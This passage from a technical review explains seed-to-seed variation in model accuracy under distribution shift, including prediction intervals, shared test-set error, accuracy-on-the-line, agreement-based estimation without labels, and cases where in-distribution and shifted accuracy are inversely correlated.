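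$$w = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(b)}{\mathrm{Var}(b) + \sigma^2/\sum\delta^2}.$$

With the same noise of 2 points, $w$ is 0.83. If the average slope is −5 and the slope fitted to one copy's data alone is −9, the model's estimate for that copy is about −8.3.

The mixed-effects model is most useful when the copies have not all gone through the same tests. Ginjala and colleagues had data of this kind. They varied how strongly their speech recogniser compresses audio, and trained six seeds at one setting, three at each of two others and only one at each of the remaining two. For their main analysis, they used the complete part of the grid, with three seeds at each of three settings. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in one measure of the gap between ethnic groups, and the compression for 8%. With one run per combination, they could not tell whether compression affected some seeds more than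 others or whether the remaining variation was noise. A sweep with only two measured shifts has the same problem, unless the tester can estimate the noise separately, for example from the number of test images.

None of these methods checks whether individual copies follow straight lines. Suppose five copies each drop abruptly from 90% to 50% accuracy, the first at $\delta = 1$, the second at $\delta = 2$, and so on up to $\delta = 5$. Their average accuracy falls by a steady 8 points per unit of $\delta$, although no copy declines gradually. The tester should plot each copy's sweep before fitting anything.

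If accuracy is transformed, the average also depends on whether the tester converts the forecasts back to accuracies before or after averaging. If two copies have forecasts of 0 and 2 on the probit scale, their forecast accuracies are 50% and 97.7%, which average 74%. Averaging the probit values before converting gives 84%. To forecast the expected accuracy of a new copy, the tester should convert each forecast before averaging.

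### Predicting a new copy

A confidence interval for the average line is much narrower than a prediction interval for a new copy. If $m$ is the mean of the forecasts from $S$ seeds at some shift, $s$ is their standard deviation and $t$ is the 97.5th percentile of Student's $t$ distribution with $S-1$ degrees of freedom, the 95% intervals are

$$m \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{S}} \quad\text{(average)}, \qquad m \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{S}} \quad\text{(new copy)}.$$

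With $s = 6$, as in the example at $\delta = 3$:

| Number of seeds | Interval for the average | Interval for a new copy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±14.9 | ±29.8 |
| 5 | ±7.4 | ±18.2 |
| 20 | ±2.8 | ±12.9 |
| 50 | ±1.7 | ±12.2 |

Training with more seeds can't narrow the interval for a new copy below about ±11.8 points. To narrow it further, the developer has to make training give more consistent results, or train several copies, test them all and deploy one whose own sweep is acceptable.

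The formula assumes that the forecasts are roughly normal. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds and found that in-distribution accuracy had a single, fairly narrow peak. The distribution of accuracy under shift may be less regular. The tester can avoid assuming normality by using the range from the lowest forecast to the highest. If the seeds are interchangeable, a new copy's forecast falls outside this range with probability $2/(S+1)$, which is about 10% for 20 seeds and 5% for 39.

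Resampling gives a standard error for the average line without assuming normality. The tester draws 20 seeds at random from the 20, with replacement, keeps the whole sweep of each seed drawn, refits the average line, and repeats this a few thousand times. Resampling individual points would wrongly treat them as independent, as pooled regression does. For the BERT models, the tester would resample pretrainings first and then the fine-tunings within each. With only five pretrainings, the standard error would still be about 11% too small, because resampling underestimates variation when there are few units.

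### Errors from a shared test set

Developers usually test all the copies on the same examples. If those examples are unusually easy, every copy's measured accuracy is too high, and averaging over more copies doesn't remove the error.

The size of this shared error depends on how often the copies disagree. Suppose that accuracy is 80% on a test set of 1,000 images, and that two copies differ in whether they are right on 10% of the images. Write $p_i$ for the share of copies that are right on image $i$. The variance of a single copy's result on a random image splits into two parts:

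$$0.8 \times 0.2 = \mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)] = 0.11 + 0.05.$$

The second part is half the 10% disagreement rate. A single copy's measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.16/1000}$, or 1.3 points. Averaging over an unlimited number of copies removes only the second part, which leaves a standard error of $\sqrt{0.11/1000}$, or 1.0 point. Reducing the error further requires more images.

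If every step of the sweep uses altered versions of the same photographs, an unusually easy set raises accuracy at every step. Part of this error cancels in the slope but not in the intercept. If each step uses different photographs, the errors are independent and the slope is less precise.

More test data reduces sampling error but not the variation between seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded a test set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the sampling interval for a ratio of error rates became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22. On another dataset, error rates for the worst-served group spanned 4.68 points across six seeds, while the sampling interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. Most published fairness results include either no interval or only a sampling interval.

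### Is the variation between seeds just noise?

On the original distribution, differences in accuracy between random seeds are mostly luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10. Their test accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.149 points. Jordan then divided the test images in half. The quarter of the copies that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their advantage was almost entirely luck.

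To separate luck from real differences, Jordan derives an unbiased estimate of the variance in true error across copies:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\text{test error}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of test images. The subtracted term is the variance that would arise if each copy's mistakes were independent of one another. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the true standard deviation comes out at only 0.033 points.

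Under distribution shift, random seeds produce real differences in accuracy. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18 on ImageNet and estimated that the true standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary test images and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan leaves the cause of this increase as an open question.

D'Amour and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a permutation test, which compares the observed variation in accuracy with the variation expected if mistakes were distributed at random among the copies. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the $p$-value was 0.203, so chance alone would produce at least as much variation about a fifth of the time. On ObjectNet it was 0.002.

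A rough calculation gives a similar result. Two of the ResNet-50 copies give different answers on 16% of the 50,000 ImageNet test images. If their mistakes were independent, the standard deviation of accuracy would be at most $\sqrt{0.08/50{,}000}$, or 0.13 points, and the observed value is 0.11. For pixelated images, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.18 points, but the observed standard deviation is 2.4.

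### Why in-distribution accuracy doesn't reveal the robust copies

If the differences in measured in-distribution accuracy are mostly noise, they can't predict much. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, true differences account for only about 5% of the variance in test accuracy. Even if a copy's true in-distribution accuracy perfectly determined its accuracy under shift, the correlation with its measured accuracy would be at most $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$. With 50 copies, a correlation that small would often be indistinguishable from zero. The test set would need about 190,000 images, instead of 10,000, for the noise to be as small as the true differences.

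Networks with different architectures can differ in accuracy by tens of points, so noise of 0.1 points hardly affects a comparison between them. There can therefore be a strong correlation across architectures even when none is visible across seeds.

D'Amour and colleagues found mostly weak correlations across seeds. The rank correlation between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy was 0.22 for ResNet-50, with a 95% interval that included zero, and 0.47 for BiT. The BiT copies initialized the new layer's weights in three different ways, which may have contributed to their higher correlation. The team also fine-tuned 100 BERT models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the standard test correlated with accuracy on misspelled sentences (about 0.4), but hardly at all with accuracy in most of the other stress tests.

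More test data might not help. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, argue that in-distribution accuracy can't identify the model that will perform best under shift without further assumptions. If the background and the shape of an object predict the label equally well in training, a model that uses the background can have the same in-distribution accuracy as one that uses the shape. Someone has to specify that shape is the relevant feature, for instance by choosing a suitable stress test.

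Teney and colleagues also note that different starting weights don't always produce substantially different models, so they add a penalty during training that pushes the models to rely on different features. Changing the seed shows how much results vary under ordinary retraining, which is the right basis for a prediction interval. But it doesn't show the full range of models that would fit the training data equally well, so a change to the training procedure could produce a slope outside the range seen across seeds.

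### Cases where the seed matters little

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, found little variation between seeds on tabular data, such as survey answers and medical records. They trained five kinds of model on three datasets, with three seeds for each combination. They also repeated the search for good training settings for each seed, which could have added to the variation. The 95% confidence intervals for the three seeds overlapped in all but a few cases.

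Whether the intervals overlap depends on the size of the test set. The shifted test set for predicting which colleges have low completion rates had only 1,352 examples, so the intervals extended about 2 points either way. One type of neural network scored 85.9%, 85.0% and 83.0% with the three seeds, and its intervals still overlapped. The test set for predicting high blood pressure had over 500,000 examples, so the intervals were much narrower. A simple neural network scored 58.3%, 59.7% and 59.8%, a real difference, although its in-distribution accuracy varied by only half a point. CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, scored 59.9%, 59.9% and 60.0%.

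One copy may therefore be enough to forecast the accuracy of a model like CatBoost to within a percentage point, but three seeds are too few to be sure. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports much more variation in a different measure, the share of inputs for which a mathematical proof guarantees that small changes won't alter the prediction. That share had a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points across ten seeds.

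### Comparing two training methods

Variation between seeds also raises the evidence needed to claim that one training method is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add it to the usual standard error of the difference between methods A and B:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \mathrm{SE}_{\text{test}}^2 + \tau_A^2 + \tau_B^2,$$

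where $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ are the standard deviations across seeds. If both are 1 point, the standard error is at least 1.4 points even with unlimited test data. With one copy of each method, a lead of 1 point would then have about a 24% chance of pointing to the wrong method, and a lead of 2.3 points would be needed to bring that chance down to 5%. In simulations with finite test sets, Sanchez and colleagues found that the lead had to exceed 3 points. They took the figure of 1 point from medical-imaging studies with at most a few hundred test cases, where the standard deviation ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points, and they expect less variation on larger datasets.

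Training more copies of each method reduces the seed terms, but a few copies don't reduce the uncertainty much. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared two versions of a system with three seeds each on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of ImageNet objects. The mean accuracies differed by only 0.03 points, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.8 to 1.7, so the result doesn't establish that the versions perform equally well.

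The required lead can be much bigger under a large shift than on the original data. Ginjala and colleagues use the rule that two single runs must differ by 2.77 standard deviations ($1.96\sqrt{2}$) before the difference exceeds what the seed alone would usually produce. In the random-slope example, this threshold is 0.3 points at $\delta = 0$ and 16.6 points at $\delta = 3$. Averaging over 20 copies of each method would lower the threshold at $\delta = 3$ to 3.7 points.

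These allowances apply to claims about training methods. A developer choosing between two existing copies can test both and needs to allow only for sampling error in the test data.

The required number of seeds is hard to estimate. A standard deviation estimated from six runs has a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 2.4 times the estimate. The number of seeds needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the true requirement could be about six times the estimated one. Ginjala and colleagues therefore treat their figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude. They also found that the requirement changed when they increased the training data from 460 to 960 hours of speech, so developers can't safely reuse an estimate from a different training set-up.

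## Does accuracy on the original data predict accuracy under shift across models?

For many shifts, a model's accuracy on the original data predicts its accuracy on the shifted data to within a few percentage points. The prediction comes from a line that relates the two accuracies across different models under the same shift. A developer who has tested older models on a labelled shifted dataset can use the line to estimate a new model's accuracy on that dataset. Sometimes the line can be estimated without labels, from how often pairs of models make the same prediction.

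### A second test set for CIFAR-10

One of the first such lines came from a check for overfitting. Researchers had spent years choosing CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy on the same 10,000 test images, so the published accuracies might have been too high. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected about 2,000 new images from the same source, matched the original mix of subcategories, and tested 30 models on both sets.

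Every model did worse on the new images, by 4 to 15 points, but the ranking hardly changed. The best-fit line was

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} \approx 1.62\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 65.5\%.$$

Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.6 extra points on the new ones. The newest models gained more on the new images than on the old ones, whereas they should have gained less if developers had overfitted to the old test set.

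Recht and colleagues suggest how a line could arise. Suppose the test images are either easy or hard, and a model with error rate $e$ on the easy ones has error rate $\kappa e$ on the hard ones, with the same $\kappa$ for every model. If hard images make up a share $p$ of the original set and $q$ of the new one, then

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{orig}} = e\,[1 + (\kappa-1)p], \qquad \mathrm{err}_{\text{new}} = e\,[1 + (\kappa-1)q].$$

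Dividing one by the other removes $e$, the only quantity that differs between models:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1 + (\kappa-1)q}{1 + (\kappa-1)p}\;\mathrm{err}_{\text{orig}}.$$

With $\kappa = 5$, an increase in the share of hard images from 10% to 32% gives a slope of about 1.6.

This is a mixture shift, but the line arises for a different reason than in a sweep over $q$. In a sweep, a single classifier's accuracy is linear in $q$ whatever its accuracy on each group. Here $q$ is fixed and the classifiers vary, so they lie on a line only if their error rates on the two groups are linearly related.

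The team meant the model as an illustration, and it doesn't quite fit. It implies that the shift multiplies every classifier's error rate by the same factor, but the factor was 1.7 for AlexNet and 3.1 for one of the more accurate networks. Adding a constant to the error rate on hard images, so that it becomes $c + \kappa e$, gives the line the required intercept. Even a classifier that makes no mistakes on easy images would then misclassify some hard ones.

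### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues showed that the pattern was much more general and named it accuracy on the line. They evaluated more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to vision transformers. These are some of their fits on the probit scale:

| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The new test set of Recht and colleagues | 0.995 | 1,060 |
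| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, a separate dataset | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial brightness changes | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a re-collected test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photos | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more of the same data moved it along the line but not off it. Pretraining on other data sometimes moved it off the line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10 and satellite images but formed a separate line for wildlife photos, possibly because ImageNet shows animals from more viewpoints. (The table's last row covers only networks without pretraining.) A few shifts, such as testing on tissue images from a different hospital, produced no clear line.

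A linear fit can have a high $R^2$ and still make sizeable errors when the models differ widely in accuracy. For 66 ImageNet models with original accuracies from 21% to 83%, Mania and Sra report that a line through the raw accuracies had an $R^2$ of 0.988 but was off by 4.4 points for one model. On the probit scale, the largest error was about 1 point.

Miller and colleagues also prove that a line appears in a simple case. As before, the two classes are normal with means $\pm\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has accuracy $A = \Phi(\theta^\top\mu / \|\theta\|\sigma)$. Let the shift replace $\mu$ with $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and multiply $\sigma$ by $\gamma$. The accuracy $A'$ under the shift then satisfies

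$$\Phi^{-1}(A') = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The first term is a line whose slope, $\alpha/\gamma$, is the same for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers, but it is small in high dimensions because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. With 3,072 dimensions and $\beta = \gamma\sigma$, there is at least a 95% probability that it stays below 0.05, which changes accuracy by at most 2 points.

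The proof requires $\Delta$ to be independent of the classifier. Pretraining data that resemble the shifted distribution could break this assumption and put a model above the line.

### The argument from nested errors

Mania and Sra's argument depends on how the models' errors overlap, and it doesn't assume normally distributed data or linear classifiers. Take three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and suppose that each gets right every image the weaker ones get right. Then there are 10% of images that only the two better models get right, and another 10% that only the best model gets right. If the shift multiplies the probability of both sets by the same factor, both gaps in accuracy change by that factor, so the three models still fall on a line when accuracy under shift is plotted against original accuracy.

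If the factors are $1+s$ and $1+t$ instead, the middle model misses the line through the other two by

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 + 0.1}\,|s - t| = 0.05\,|s-t|.$$

For the shift from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, the factors ranged from 0.69 to 1.38, excluding a small additive allowance. The error for the middle model is then at most 3.5 points, or 5.5 with the allowance.

Neither assumption is enough by itself. If errors are nested but the shift is unrestricted, accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% can become 50%, 90% and 90%. If the shift stays within the ImageNetV2 limits but errors are independent, the same accuracies can become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle model last.

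Real models are close to nested, meaning that a stronger model correctly classifies most of the images that a weaker one does. For any two of the 66 ImageNet models, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on less than 9% of images, and for 76% of pairs this happened on less than 5%. If two models had accuracies of 60% and 80% and made independent errors, it would happen on 12% of images.

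The argument works less well for the test set where the line was first found. Between the old and new CIFAR-10 images, the probabilities of some small sets grew so much that covering them takes a factor of 2.7, which makes the guarantee very loose. The argument also assumes that models are similar. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* notes that earlier studies of agreement gave no conditions under which independently trained models will agree, and looks for some.

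The question was therefore still open when *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) appeared.

### Effective robustness

If accuracy under shift mostly follows original accuracy, a new training method can score higher on shifted data simply because it produces better models overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two effects. They fit a curve $\beta(x)$ that gives the expected shifted accuracy of an ordinary model with original accuracy $x$, and define effective robustness as the height above it:

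$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The first is 11 points above the CIFAR-10 line given earlier and the second is 4 points below it, although the second has the higher shifted accuracy. A model with zero effective robustness can still lose a lot of accuracy if the line predicts a large drop.

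A method can also raise effective robustness by making a model worse on the original data. The team therefore defined relative robustness as the change a method makes to a model's accuracy on shifted data. For example, networks trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of neighbouring video frames. But the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points, so users would have been better off with the ordinary network.

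Among 204 ImageNet models, few methods gave any effective robustness on natural shifts, and robustness to artificial corruptions predicted it weakly at best. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but it added only 1 to 2 points for the best-known accurate models. One network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2. CLIP, released the following year, was the first clear exception on ImageNetV2, according to Mania and Sra.

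The same correction is useful for comparing two shifted test sets. Language models that do well on one tend to do well on the other because they are better models. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore removes the part of each score that in-distribution performance predicts and correlates what is left.

### Estimating the line without labels

Fitting the line normally requires labels for the shifted data. For neural networks, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) estimated it without those labels by using agreement, the share of inputs on which two models make the same prediction. When the models' accuracies on the original and shifted data fell on a line, their agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

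The simpler of their two methods has five steps:

1. Collect several networks trained for the same task, and measure each one's accuracy on labelled original data.
2. For every pair, measure agreement on the original data and on the unlabelled shifted data.
3. Convert all the agreements to the probit scale, and fit a line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$ through the pairs.
4. Check the fit. If the pairs scatter widely, accuracy is probably not on a line either, and the forecast is unreliable.
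5. Forecast each network's shifted accuracy as $\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(A) + b\big)$, where $A$ is its original accuracy.

On the re-collected CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205, compared with 0.842 and −0.216 for the accuracy line. For a network with 95% original accuracy, the forecast is 88.6% from the agreement line and 87.9% from the accuracy line. On another re-collection, CIFAR-10.2, the slopes differed more (0.839 for agreement and 0.768 for accuracy), and the agreement line's forecast for the same network would be 4 percentage points too high.

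The second method also uses each pair's own agreement. Write $z_i$ and $z'_i$ for network $i$'s original and shifted accuracy on the probit scale, and $g_{ij}$ and $g'_{ij}$ for the two agreements of networks $i$ and $j$. If accuracy and agreement share a line, subtracting one equation from the other removes $b$:

$$\frac{z'_i + z'_j}{2} = g'_{ij} + a\left(\frac{z_i + z_j}{2} - g_{ij}\right).$$

Every term on the right-hand side is known. Each pair of networks gives the average of their two unknown accuracies, and least squares solves for each network's accuracy. With three networks, the forecast for the first is the average for pair 1–2 plus the average for pair 1–3 minus the average for pair 2–3. A network's forecast falls if it agrees with the others less than the line predicts.

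The agreement method had an average error of 1.1 points on the re-collected CIFAR-10 set, 1.3 on satellite images and 2.1 on ImageNetV2. A method based on a single network's confidence did about as well, with errors of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.1 points. On tissue images from a new hospital, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line, the errors were 5.5 points for the agreement method and 11.9 for the confidence method. A tester can at least recognize such cases, because the points on the agreement plot don't fall on a line.

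A developer with only one network can use checkpoints saved during its training. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this gave an average error of 2.2 points.

Agreement depends only on the inputs, so the method would have missed the whole decline in the mental-health survey sweep, where only the labels changed.

### How different the models have to be

Many developers now fine-tune a large pretrained network, or foundation model, instead of training from scratch. Copies fine-tuned from the same network can be so similar that they agree too often under shift. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of making the copies differ: starting the final layer (the "head") from different random weights, presenting the training data in different orders, and training on different random subsets of the data.

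Only random heads reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With different data orders or different data subsets, agreement fell too little under shift, so the accuracy forecasts were too high. For heads trained on top of CLIP and tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average error was 15% of the true accuracy with random heads, 37% with different orders and 36% with different subsets. For language models answering questions about Reddit posts, the errors were 3.5%, 9.6% and 13.9%, respectively.

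Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, help to explain this. They use the two-class normal model, with a shift that only rescales the means or the spread, so that every linear classifier's accuracy lies exactly on a line with slope $m = \alpha/\gamma$. Agreement also depends on the similarity $r$ of two classifiers, which is the correlation between their scores within a class:

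$$\text{agreement} = \Phi_2(z_1, z_2; r) + \Phi_2(-z_1, -z_2; r).$$

Here $\Phi_2$ is the joint cumulative distribution function of two standard normal variables with correlation $r$. The first term is the probability that both classifiers are right, and the second is the probability that both are wrong. The shift replaces $z_1$ and $z_2$ with $mz_1$ and $mz_2$ and does not change $r$.

Take two classifiers with 84% original accuracy and a shift with $m = 0.6$, which lowers their accuracy to 72.6%. A tester who estimates the slope from their agreement gets a forecast that depends on $r$:

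| Similarity $r$ | Original agreement | Shifted agreement | Forecast accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 60.2% | 66.1% |
| 0.3 | 77.4% | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| 0.8 | 87.8% | 83.0% | 79.4% |

The forecast is right only when the similarity is about 0.3. As the shift grows, the range of similarities that give a correct forecast narrows and moves closer to zero.

Training from random starting weights can produce roughly the right similarity. The theory treats a partly trained classifier as $w = a\,w^* + b\,\epsilon$, where $w^*$ is the best possible classifier, $\epsilon$ is left over from the random start, and $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. When the data vary equally in all directions, the similarity of two classifiers is

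$$r = a_1 a_2 + b_1 b_2\,\epsilon_1^\top \epsilon_2.$$

In high dimensions, two independent random starts are almost perpendicular, so the last term nearly vanishes. If the best classifier has 97.7% accuracy, two classifiers with 84% have $a = 0.5$ and a similarity of about 0.25, close to what the method needs. If the best classifier has only 88.5% accuracy, the same two classifiers have a similarity of about 0.69, which is too high. If both classifiers start from the same head, $\epsilon_1 = \epsilon_2$ and equally trained copies have a similarity of 1, which would explain why reordering the data wasn't enough.

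The theory also predicts that agreement will fit a line poorly when most of the variation in the data lies in a few directions, because the similarities then vary widely between pairs. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter found such concentrated variation in CLIP's representation of noisy images. Under Gaussian noise, accuracy was close to a line ($R^2 = 0.93$), but agreement was much less so ($R^2 = 0.78$). Agreement can therefore fit a line poorly even when accuracy fits one well.

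Saxena and colleagues also tested a mix of language models from the GPT-2, OPT and Llama families instead of copies of a single foundation model. Accuracy and agreement again followed the same linear trend. These models are old by current standards, and the method was unreliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning.

Later tests on a wider range of shifts have been less encouraging. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of predicting accuracy without labels, including agreement on the line, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Most methods ranked performance well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts, such as changes of camera location, background or demographic group. Earlier studies relied heavily on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which may have made the methods look more dependable than they are.

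### Why the line doesn't describe a sweep

A line across models has its own slope and intercept at each value of the shift parameter $\delta$:

$$\Phi^{-1}\big(A_i(\delta)\big) = m(\delta)\,\Phi^{-1}\big(A_i(0)\big) + c(\delta).$$

A plot at one shift gives $m$ and $c$ only at that shift. To forecast model $i$'s accuracy at a larger shift, the tester needs to know how $m$ and $c$ change with $\delta$, which can't be learned by adding more models to the plot.

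Two shifts in the normal model show how much this matters. In one, the tester adds independent noise whose standard deviation is $\delta$ times the original, so $m(\delta) = 1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. In the other, the class means move steadily towards each other, with $m(\delta) = 1 - 0.293\,\delta$. At $\delta = 1$, both slopes are 0.707, so the plots across models are identical, and a classifier with 97.7% original accuracy scores 92% under either shift. At $\delta = 3$, the same classifier scores 74% with the added noise and 60% with the moving means.

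A developer who has measured the line at several values of $\delta$ can use a new model's original accuracy to predict its accuracy at those values, but only if the new model stays on the line at each one. If all models stayed on the line, their ranking would never change, because a rising line preserves order. In the image sweeps by Dünkel and colleagues, rankings changed with the strength of the shift, so not all of those models stayed on a rising line.

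## When does the relation across models weaken or reverse?

The relation reverses when models become more accurate on the original data by relying on features that lead to wrong predictions under the shift. It weakens when only some models do this, or when models with the same original accuracy rely on different features.

The invented product-review classifiers from earlier illustrate this. One used sentiment as a clue to the label and the other ignored it. The table adds a third, halfway between them. As before, $\gamma$ is the share of reviews whose label and sentiment agree, and its original value is 0.3.

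| Reliance on sentiment | Accuracy at $\gamma = 0.3$ | At $\gamma = 0.5$ | At $\gamma = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Partial | 84.8% | 82.3% | 78.5% |
| Full | 87.5% | 82.5% | 75.0% |

The classifier that performs best on the original data performs worst at $\gamma = 0.8$. A classifier that relies fully on sentiment gains 13 points on reviews where label and sentiment disagree and loses 12 points where they agree. The line through the three classifiers therefore slopes upwards for $\gamma$ below 0.52 and downwards above it. A developer who fitted the line at $\gamma = 0.4$ would not see the reversal.

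### Inverse correlations on real data

In published results, the line relating models' performance on shifted data to their performance on the original data nearly always slopes upwards. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that this is partly because of how researchers choose the models. Their main example is Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images in which the shifted data come from a different hospital. Miller and colleagues had already found no clear line on this dataset.

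The team started from ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds. They retrained each network's last layer with ten new seeds and for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 models. For nearly all of the ten networks, longer training raised accuracy on the original hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The changes were at most a few points.

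To cover a wider range, the team also trained last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty for relying on the same features. Among these 24,000 models, accuracy at the new hospital tended to rise with original accuracy up to a peak and then fall, though this pattern was clearer for some networks than for others.

The inverse pattern is easy to miss. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical strip, because original accuracy was almost constant while accuracy at the new hospital varied widely. A large earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues found similar strips and reported no trade-off. Many benchmarks also recommend keeping the checkpoint with the highest original accuracy, which discards the models that could show a trade-off.

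The team looked for the same pattern in five more datasets, recording accuracy after every epoch, and found inverse correlations of widely varying strength in four. The trade-off was clear when models sorted abstracts of scientific preprints into 172 categories and the test abstracts came from a different period. For yearbook portraits, the two accuracies mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models. For Waterbirds and a set of online comments, the team measured worst-group accuracy, so the trade-off there is between average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group.

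These results matter most for choosing between good models. A line fitted across a wide range of models can correctly predict that a 95% model beats an 80% one but incorrectly predict whether five more epochs will help. Checkpoints from a single run, which Baek and colleagues used to estimate a line without labels, can lie on both sides of the peak.

Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how common inverse correlations are. The trade-off isn't inevitable even on Camelyon17, since methods that build in more knowledge of the task have beaten all the team's models on both accuracies.

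### Label noise and nuisance features

Training on wrong labels can also reverse the relation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. They coloured the digits so that colour was associated with the label, and flipped a share of the training labels. They trained the network until it fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The shifted test set had correct labels and a weaker association between colour and label.

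When 0% or 15% of labels were flipped, models with higher original accuracy were also more accurate under the shift. When 20% or 25% were flipped, those with higher original accuracy were less accurate under it. The overall level of accuracy under the shift changed far more than this trend did, falling from roughly 85–88% without label noise to 40–44% with 25% noise, which is worse than guessing.

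The team then trained over 400 networks on satellite images, with an artificial association between region and label. With clean labels, the relation was positive. With label noise, it was negative among networks that fitted every training label, and positive but weaker among those that did not, for example because training stopped early. The association with region alone therefore did not reverse the relation.

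The explanation is that a classifier can't use the relevant features to fit a wrong label, because they point to the right one. It has to memorise the mislabelled example through nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the true label, and is then exposed to any shift that changes them.

Sanyal and colleagues make this precise for a linear classifier, which predicts "positive" when its score $w^\top x$ is above zero. The shift adds a random amount $\delta_i$, with mean $\nu_i$, to each nuisance feature and leaves the relevant features alone. Let $m$ be the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses. There are three conditions:

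1. The weight on each of these $m$ features has a size between $\tau$ and $M$, with $\tau > 0$.
2. The shift tends to lower the score: $-\sum w_i\nu_i \ge g\sum |w_i|$ for some $g > 0$, where both sums run over the $m$ features.
3. The largest score of any example, $C$, is at most $\tau g m$.

If the $\delta_i$ are independent and $\sigma$ limits their spread, the probability that the shift turns a given positive prediction negative is at least

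$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\tau g m - C)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2 m}\right).$$

The shift lowers the average score by at least $\tau g m$, which grows in proportion to $m$. The random variation around that average grows only with $\sqrt{m}$, so with enough nuisance features almost every positive prediction flips. With $\tau = M = 0.1$, $g = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 1$, the bound is 0 for 20 nuisance features, 71% for 40 and over 99.9% for 100. If only some examples have scores low enough to meet the third condition, a corollary gives a similar bound for that share of the data.

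More training data may not help, because the number of wrong labels grows with the dataset. In a simulation with one relevant feature and 299 nuisance features, larger noisy datasets led the classifier to use more nuisance features and give them more weight. Original accuracy rose because the classifier also learned the relevant feature better, but accuracy under the shift fell. With clean labels, both accuracies rose. With 20% label noise, accuracy under the shift was already close to 50% and fell by only two or three points.

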